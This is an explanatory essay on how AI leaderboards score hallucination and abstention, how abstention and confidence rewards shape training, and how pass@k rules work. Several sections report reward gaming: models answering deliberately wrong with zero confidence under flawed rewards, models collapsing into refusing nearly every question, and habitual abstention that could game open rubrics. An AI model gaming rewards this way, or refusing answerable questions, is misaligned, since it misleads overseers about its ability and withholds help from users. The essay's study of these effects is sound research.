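OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three months after AA-Omniscience entered the Intelligence Index. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 still led the index by 3 points because its results on the rest of the index outweighed the points it lost to hallucination. If it had matched Opus 4.7's hallucination rate without losing accuracy, it would have gained another 3.1 points and doubled its lead. OpenAI had given Artificial Analysis access to the model before release, so it clearly took an interest in the results, but the model it released did not earn those extra points.

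The Chinese lab DeepSeek released two models in the same week with even higher hallucination rates, 94% for V4 Pro and 96% for V4 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) noted that V4 Pro's net score was 11 points higher than that of its predecessor, V3.2, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. V3.2's accuracy and net score imply a hallucination rate of about 82%. At v4.0 weights, the rise to 94% slightly outweighed the gain in correct answers, and V4 Pro earned about 0.1 points less from the benchmark than V3.2.

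Both labs later moved in the direction the benchmark rewards. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that a July update to V4 Flash raised its net score by 7 points, entirely because the model hallucinated less. If accuracy stayed the same, its hallucination rate fell from 96% to roughly 85%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped Artificial Analysis' September *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a net score of 44. Its accuracy was no higher than 65%, so its hallucination rate was at most about 64%.

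By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in September, 67%, and a net score of 43. Those figures imply a hallucination rate of about 73%, twice that of Opus 4.7.

The table shows how confident each of these models would need to be, under each of the two sets of weights, for one more answer to raise its index score. Accuracy figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the net score and hallucination rate, and Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is calculated from its accuracy and net score. The last two rows use the October 2026 questions.

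| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Threshold, v4.0 weights | Threshold, v5.0 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | over 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | over 100% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | over 100% | about 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43%* | 94% | over 100% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46%* | 36% | 84% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69%* | over 100% | about 100% |
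| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59%* | 11% | 77% | 58% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could have gained a lot under v4.0 by abstaining more, but neither did. This is evidence against the idea that labs tune every release to the index. The index may still have a slower effect, since a lab may have settled much of a model's training before January.

The scoring rule can also change how models rank on the current leaderboard. At v5.0 weights, AA-Omniscience contributes about 10.3 points to Carbon's index score and 8.4 to Fable 5.1's. If all 15 available points depended on accuracy, Fable 5.1 would lead 10.2 to 8.8.

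### Other explanations for the fall

This before-and-after comparison is the weakest grade of evidence, and several other things changed in the same year.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test's 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000. It dropped questions that most models could already answer, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected errors. Most models scored lower as a result, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the old and new scores. That warning applies to comparisons between Gemini 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the figures for Gemini 4 come from the new questions and the 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from the old ones.

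Still, the new questions are unlikely to explain a drop of that size. Fable 5.1 appears near the top of both leaderboards. Its accuracy went from 67% to 68% and its net score from 43 to 46, so its implied hallucination rate fell only from about 73% to 69%. One model isn't enough to show how the change affected Google's models, but the new questions would need to have a much larger effect to explain a fall from 50% to 11% or 4%. The fall from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't depend on the new questions.

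Artificial Analysis has also changed the model that grades the answers, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash and then, in August 2026, to GPT-5.6 Luna. It reported that scores rose slightly with the August update, which covered several evaluations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a new grader marks nearly correct answers as partially correct more often, the hallucination rate falls even when the tested model's answers stay the same.

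A model's hallucination rate can also rise because the model knows more. Claude Opus 4.7 answered about 46% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, while Fable 5.1, in September, answered 67% correctly and 24% wrongly. Fable 5.1 gave 21 more right answers per 100 questions and only about 4 more wrong ones, yet its hallucination rate was twice as high. Most of the rise comes from the denominator, because the rate is a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and Fable 5.1 had fewer of these. If Opus 4.7 had learned the answers to 21 questions on which it used to abstain, its rate would have risen from 36% to about 59% with no new errors. The rate therefore exaggerates how much more willing Anthropic's newer model is to guess. Growing knowledge can't explain Google's first big improvement, though, since accuracy barely changed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

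Better instruction-following might explain some of it. In their published prompt, Jackson and colleagues tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model trained to follow instructions more closely would abstain more often on this test, even if its developer had never thought about hallucination. Without such a prompt, it might guess as before, so we can't tell from the scores alone how Gemini 4 behaves in everyday use.

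Labs also have commercial reasons to reduce hallucination. Whatever leaderboards reward, customers who use a model for legal or medical work have good reason to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku already had a hallucination rate of 26% when the benchmark first appeared, which suggests that a lab can act without this leaderboard. But developers and business buyers watch Artificial Analysis's rankings closely, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Responding to the index may therefore be the same as responding to customers.

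The benchmark and any changes in the labs' training may also share a cause. In September 2025, two months before the benchmark launched, Kalai and colleagues published a preprint arguing against right-or-wrong scoring. Jackson and colleagues cite it as a reason for building the benchmark. Researchers at Google and xAI could have read the same argument and changed their training with no leaderboard in mind.

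A lab's statement that it had rewarded abstention in training would be better evidence than any of these scores. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain, but it is describing what language models can do rather than how it trained any of the models on the leaderboard. Even if a lab said that it had rewarded abstention, we wouldn't know why unless it also named the benchmark or the index as a reason.

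The index did make models that decline to guess more attractive. Before January 2026, a version of Gemini 3 Pro that abstained more would have looked no better in the index, and slightly worse on any accuracy test where it withheld a guess that would have been right. VentureBeat notes that v4.0 also removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three benchmarks that AI companies often cite in their marketing. All three gave credit only for correct answers. Artificial Analysis also answered Kalai and colleagues' objection to separate hallucination tests by putting its penalty for wrong answers into a headline score.

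### Whether a model can win by abstaining too often

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question has a hallucination rate of zero. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The hallucination rate gives no credit for knowledge, so it can't measure reliability by itself.

The net score offers some protection against excessive abstention, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at launch. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggested reducing the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point, so that a model would break even by answering with a 33% chance of being right, rather than 50%. Artificial Analysis has kept the full penalty, but the problem has largely gone away because models have improved and the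 leaders now score far above 0.

The Intelligence Index is easier to exploit. At v4.0 weights, a model that always abstained would have earned 6.25 points from AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.5, which led the whole index, earned about 4.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 6.6. The later weights reduced the advantage of abstaining but didn't remove it. A model that always abstains now earns 5 points. GPT-5.5 would earn 6.4, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would earn about 4.6 on its April results, less than MiniCPM5-1B gets from its 1% hallucination rate alone.

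Abstaining wouldn't help a lab's model across the whole index. HLE-Diamond, which makes up 10% of v5.0, gives credit only for correct answers, and the index's coding and office tasks give little or no credit for declining. This combination rewards a model that abstains on AA-Omniscience and attempts everything elsewhere. A model can easily learn to do this because AA-Omniscience's prompt tells it to admit when it doesn't know.

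The grading rules also allow some hedging. In one of the examples given to the grader, a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two philosophers, one of whom is correct. The grader must count this reply as not attempted, so the model isn't penalized for the wrong name. A user might well find such a reply helpful. A rounded figure can count as partially correct, which also avoids the penalty, but the grader must mark some incomplete answers wrong, such as "1.5" for version 1.5.0.

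Gemini 4 Argon is the model most likely to be abstaining too much. Despite its 4% hallucination rate, it isn't among the top three on net score, where the third-place model scored 46. Its accuracy therefore can't be above about 49%, roughly ten points below Carbon's. Argon might know less, or it might be withholding answers that are probably right. Withholding them would lower both its net score and its index score, since its break-even chance under v5.0 is about 50%.

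Telling Argon to make a best guess every time, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, could distinguish these explanations. If more than half of its extra guesses were right, it would be abstaining too often even for a leaderboard that deducts a full point for every error.

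## Training rewards that pay for abstaining or for accurate confidence

A leaderboard that penalizes wrong answers gives labs a reason to train more cautious models. The most direct way to do this is to change the training reward. A lab can replace a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else with the values that AA-Omniscience uses for its net score: +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

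Suppose a model tries a question eight times under GRPO. It gets two answers right and five wrong, and abstains once. Subtracting the group's average from each reward gives these advantages:

| Reward | Group average | Each right answer | Each wrong answer | The abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| +1, 0, −1 | −0.375 | +1.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |

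Training with the first reward discourages the abstention exactly as strongly as it discourages each error, whereas training with the second reward encourages the abstention.

The three-way reward favours abstaining only when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. If the model had got four answers right and three wrong, the abstention's advantage would have been −0.125. In general, if a group of G answers has R right and W wrong, and each error carries a penalty of L, an abstention has an advantage of (LW − R)/G. This is positive only when the share of right answers among the attempts is below L/(1 + L), the same threshold below which guessing loses points on a leaderboard with that penalty. The other answers in the group estimate the model's chance of being right, so nobody has to label which questions it should decline.

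### Two studies of three-way rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They compared the three-way reward with one that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for an error or an abstention. The two rewards differ only in how they score abstentions. The earlier evidence that reasoning training weakens abstention lacked this comparison.

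The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets. The remaining responses are abstentions.

| Model | Before training, right / wrong | Two-way reward, right / wrong | Three-way reward, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with retrieved documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
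| Qwen, with retrieved documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

The two-way reward nearly eliminated abstention and produced the most accurate model in every row. Models trained with the three-way reward were 6 to 10 points less accurate but made well under half as many errors. For Llama with documents, the two models would score the same with a penalty of about 0.27 per error. The more accurate model is therefore better for a user only if a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

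Most of the abstentions were on questions the model couldn't answer. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong. Wei and colleagues also tried labeling questions as beyond the model when it failed all 256 attempts at them, and rewarding abstention on those questions. This didn't improve on the plain three-way reward.

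They also varied the training reward for abstaining and concluded that 0 worked best. That conclusion depends on their scoring rule, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives abstentions nothing. On CRAG, the model trained with a reward of 0 scored 37.2 and the one trained with half a point per abstention scored 34.7. If the test also gave half a point per abstention, the second model would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2.

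Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for errors instead. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same 80,000 logic puzzles at each of six penalties from 0 to 20. In these puzzles, each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones.

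Results were more mixed for a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on harder competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut them to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and its accuracy fell from about 89% to 63%.

Mohamadi and colleagues then scored every puzzle model under every penalty. The model trained without a penalty came first when errors were not penalized, with 0.837 points per puzzle, but scored −2.36 when the penalty was 20 per error. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 under that same penalty of 20. No model came first under every penalty, so a leaderboard's choice of penalty decides which of these models looks best.

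### Models that learn to refuse everything

Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model abstained on every puzzle when they trained it with a penalty of 20. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on 10% by step 300. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that search for information. When training started from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led to a refusal rate of 99.9%.

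GRPO can cause this early in training, when a model gets few answers right. Many groups then contain only errors and abstentions, and if an abstention gets a higher reward than an error, every abstention in such a group has a positive advantage. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap", because the model learns to abstain before it has explored enough to find correct answers. It proposes training in two stages, first having the model explore which questions it can answer, then adjusting when it abstains.

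*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that starts abstaining too often may not recover. If answering every question would lose points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer in general, even on questions it would get right, because its decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters. Once the model almost never answers, it produces almost no right answers for training to reinforce. Labs often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but as answers become rarer, the penalty's corrective effect shrinks by the same factor as the reward's. The average reward still rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

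Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the harder training questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000.

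*TruthRL* shows that the collapse isn't inevitable. Che and colleagues suggest that its training data may not have met their condition for collapse, which is that answering every question loses points overall. Both of its models did start with positive scores on CRAG when given retrieved documents. When answering from memory, they started below zero and still didn't collapse, though Qwen ended up abstaining on about two-thirds of the CRAG questions.

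The same analysis found that the original version of GRPO can cancel the effect of a lab's chosen penalty for wrong answers, because it divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight responses abstain and one answers, the answer's advantage is √7 (about +2.65) when it is right and −2.65 when it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, although with a penalty of 9 it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Removing the division, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3 for other reasons, avoids this problem.

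Three-way rewards also work poorly for the very hard training tasks that some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. A model that succeeds once in 64 tries earns −0.97 on average by attempting the task and 0 by declining, so training favours declining. A lab would probably have to keep such tasks separate or add the penalty for wrong answers later.

### Paying for accurate confidence

A lab can instead require an answer to every question, together with a stated probability that the answer is right. The reward then depends partly on how accurate that probability is. A common measure is the Brier score:

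Brier score = (q − a)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model gets its lowest expected score by stating q = p, where p is its true chance of being right.

As a reward, though, the Brier score has a serious flaw. If a model has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), or 0.24 when p is 60%. It could instead get a perfect score of 0 every time by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

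Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, repaired this by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score. When stated confidence equals p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

A deliberately wrong answer now earns 0, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with an 80% chance earns 0.64. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its confidence accurately.

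Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics. It exactly equals the total score a model would get if it were tested at every confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. At each threshold, the model answers only if its stated confidence is above t, earning 2(1 − t) for a right answer and losing 2t for a wrong one. With these amounts, answering breaks even on average when the chance of being right is t. The reward therefore trains a model for the whole range of penalties, rather than for a single penalty as a three-way reward does.

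In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer two-thirds of the questions. The resulting model answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only on correctness. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. In mathematics, its accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9%, and its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26. A leaderboard that measured only accuracy would have ranked the better-calibrated model slightly lower both times.

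Some of the improvement came from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Giving the correctness-only model the same instructions reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six unfamiliar datasets, the model trained with the new reward had a calibration error of 0.21, about half that of the correctness-only model but too high for its stated confidence to be relied on.

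### When the confidence term is too strong

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models really exploit badly designed confidence rewards. Alongside the Brier score they tried log loss, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. These are some of their accuracy results for Qwen2.5 3B, in percent:

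| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log loss only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |

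Accuracy vanished under both of the pure confidence rewards. Damani and colleagues' combined reward kept accuracy close to that of the correctness-only reward, but adding a point for correctness didn't preserve accuracy when the confidence term was too large. If the reward subtracts twice the Brier score, an answer with probability p of being correct, given with honest confidence, has an expected value of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence then scores higher, because it gets 0. With log loss, the break-even point is about 65%. Consistent with this, the models lost a larger share of their accuracy on the harder HotpotQA questions, and some gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

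The theory identifies the incentive but doesn't predict when a model will act on it. Both flawed combinations wiped out accuracy on DeepMath but reduced it much less on BigMath, even on hard questions where p was usually low. A sound incentive doesn't guarantee good results either. One reward that Tan and colleagues had proved safe from this kind of gaming still cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions from 53.1% to 33.1%.

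Che and colleagues favour rewards for stated confidence because the model must always answer during training, so it can't learn to refuse everything. The developer can set a threshold after training and withhold any answer whose confidence falls below it. They recommend giving correctness more than 1 point, because p² is almost flat near zero, so small improvements on questions the model nearly always gets wrong barely raise its reward. But Mohamadi and colleagues found that in mathematics, when errors were penalised, a model trained with their three-way reward outscored one trained to state its confidence. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty.

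### Questions that cannot be answered

The rewards so far deal with a model that may not know the answer. A question can also leave out information that anyone would need, as some in AbstentionBench do. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained two reasoning models on a mix of complete problems and problems with a missing premise. The core of their reward was:

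| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Missing information | – | 0 | 1 |

With this reward alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's abstention rate on the incomplete questions rose from 18.6% to 52.7%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. Instructing the models to check for missing information, without the extra training, raised the rates about as much, to 52.7% and 65.8%.

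The models often detected missing information but answered anyway. Before training, the DeepSeek model detected it in 45.3% of the incomplete questions, more than twice as often as it abstained. Gu and colleagues therefore required each response to begin by stating whether the question was answerable. They taught this format with 1,091 worked examples and added rewards for acting consistently with that statement. Abstention rose to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model and 72.4% for Qwen, and both models abstained over 99% of the time when they had detected a problem.

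The training also caused some unnecessary refusals. On complete questions, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.8% and Qwen's from 97.5% to 93.4%. After training, the DeepSeek model declined 7.6% of the questions it could have attempted.

This reward wouldn't discourage ordinary guessing. On a complete question, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns −1, so a model scores higher by guessing even when it has no idea of the answer. The three-way reward trains a model to recognise when it doesn't know the answer, but this one only trains it to spot defective questions.

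### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric relies on the model adjusting its behaviour to the penalty stated in the question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 12 checkpoints from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' instruction to abstain if the chance of being correct is below a given threshold.

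At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Changing the threshold had much less effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but it lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

Poor knowledge of their own abilities can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

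Training helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 17% of questions at an unfamiliar threshold of 30%, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. Training with four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but the model still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance. How often the model answered also depended on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, the first fine-tuned version answered 1% of questions, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%.

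Mohamadi and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They trained one mathematics model with varying penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

With open rubrics, a leaderboard could reward a fixed habit of abstaining as if it were good judgement. A lab could train a model to decline often whenever a prompt contains the rubric's wording, and the model would score well at whichever penalty happened to suit that habit. Testing the same questions at several thresholds would expose this, because a model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Some of Moon's checkpoints made this error or an equivalent one on up to 40% of questions.

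The results may not carry over to the strongest models. When Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, about penalties of up to 100 points, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested, however, mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Most of the models in Mohamadi and colleagues' test were older, and the test used mathematics, medical and science benchmarks, where models may be more confident than on obscure facts.

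Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead, as Che and colleagues propose. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its answer was true and adjusting the resulting probabilities with labelled questions. At a threshold of 50%, this clearly outscored the "I abstain" line. But when Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a more obscure set, the method scored worse at a 75% threshold than abstaining every time, so a developer would need labelled questions similar to those its users ask.

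### From small models to frontier labs

None of these studies documents a frontier lab using such a reward in a released model. *TruthRL* comes closest to industry, since most of its authors work at Meta, but it studies two small models and doesn't describe how Meta trains its products. In arguing publicly against right-or-wrong scoring, OpenAI didn't say how it rewards its own models. A three-way reward could explain the falling hallucination rates of Google's and xAI's models, but so could other kinds of training.

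The experiments are limited by model size. Gu and colleagues trained models with 14 and 30 billion parameters, but most of the other experiments used models with 8 billion or fewer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining hurt larger models' performance less, which is encouraging for frontier labs. A model that knows more is also less likely to lose points by answering everything, so it should be less prone to the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. But 33 of the 36 models in AA-Omniscience's first results had net scores of zero or below. By Che and colleagues' reasoning, training most of those models on similar questions with the benchmark's own scoring rule would at first have pushed them towards refusing everything.

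Leaderboards also affect whether a lab is likely to adopt these rewards. Wei and colleagues' three-way reward would have lowered a lab's score by 6 to 10 points on any benchmark that counts only right answers. Ravikumar expects such training methods to remain isolated advances as long as the main benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. Damani and colleagues' reward fits existing leaderboards better, because the model still answers every question and its accuracy fell by less than a point on the tasks it was trained on. To score higher on AA-Omniscience, though, the lab would have to replace low-confidence answers with "I don't know", through further training or in the software around the model.

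## One attempt, best of several, or right every time

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Besides scoring each answer, a leaderboard therefore needs a rule for how many attempts count and how to combine them. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. If a lab trains on the rule, it also affects which problems the model gets better at.

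### Four ways to count attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Labs and leaderboards mostly use four rules:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, which is p.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are correct, which is p^k.
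- Majority vote takes the most common final answer among k attempts and marks only that answer. Labs often label it cons@k, short for consensus, or maj@k.

The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose Model A solves each problem on half of its attempts, while Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
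| pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 50% to 97% | 50% |
| pass^8 | 0.4% | 50% |

Model A's result under majority vote depends on how often it repeats the same wrong answer. If its wrong answers are all the same, right and wrong answers are equally common and it wins about half the time. If it never repeats a mistake, two right answers out of eight are enough to win. The difference grows with more attempts. With 64 attempts, a model that is right 40% of the time wins almost every vote if no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time, but only about one vote in twenty if its wrong answers are all the same.

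*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularised pass@k in its tests of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, which solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The paper points out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can choose this way, but someone accepting an autocomplete suggestion can't. A version of Codex with extra training produced at least one working solution in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers kept only the attempt the model gave the highest average probability, it worked for 44.5%.

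A lab can raise pass@k without any training by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For one smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which cover more possible solutions, and pass@k doesn't penalise the failures.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate these scores from a sample of attempts. If c out of n attempts at a problem are correct, Chen, Tworek and colleagues use

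pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. The counterpart for pass^k counts the sets that contain only correct answers:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model gets 7 out of 10 attempts right, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts. One of these sets contains only wrong answers, so the estimate for pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. Another 35 contain only right answers, so the estimate for pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. Putting p = 0.7 straight into the earlier formulas gives 97.3% and 34.3%. On average, that shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

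Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k attempts. The same is true of pass^k, so an unbiased pass^8 score requires at least eight runs of every task, which takes a lot of compute when each run lasts hours.

### What each rule rewards in training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest, which is called the gradient. With a reward of 1 for each correct attempt, this is the gradient of pass@1. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, start from the fact that, on any single problem, the gradient of pass@k has the same direction as that of pass@1. Only its size differs, by a factor of

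k(1 − p)^(k−1)

which comes from differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k. Differentiating p^k in the same way gives a factor of k × p^(k−1) for pass^k. With k = 8, the factors are:

| Chance of solving the problem (p) | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.46 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.83 | 0.0000008 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.83 |
| 99% | 1 | almost 0 | 7.46 |

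Training for pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and gives almost no weight to those it usually solves. Training for pass^8 would instead concentrate on removing the last few errors on easy problems, and the model would learn almost nothing from hard ones. Majority voting rewards a model for giving the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Once the right answer reliably wins the vote, further accuracy on that problem adds almost nothing to the score.

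All these objectives favour a higher p on every problem, so a model that could improve without limit could satisfy them all. They conflict because the model uses the same internal settings for every problem, and a change that helps on one can hurt on another.

### Ordinary training and the number of attempts

Most RL with verifiable rewards scores each attempt separately and so aims at pass@1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect on pass@k. In mathematics, it compared base models, which had only been pretrained, with versions of the same models after RL. The RL-trained versions scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, a 32-billion-parameter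 base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained counterpart. The pattern was the same in code and visual reasoning, although the starting models there had usually already had some instruction training.

In one of the paper's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, reinforcement learning increased both the number of problems the model almost always solved and the number it never solved, and reduced the number it solved 10% or 20% of the time. The training moved the model partway from model A's pattern towards model B's.

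Yue and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that this kind of training produces no new ways of reasoning and only makes the base model's existing solutions more likely. They found that a base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 competition problems that its trained version could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions.

A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems the base model had solved. For 24 out of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Luck is even less likely to explain the results in code, where a program must pass every test.

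Despite Yue and colleagues' finding, someone who asks a question once gets a right answer more often from the trained model than from the base model. A right answer among 128 attempts is useful only if something can identify it. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its usefulness.

Reinforcement learning may not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, though the base model still scored higher at large k. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its answers more varied closed only part of the gap. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's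 ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. With this method, both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

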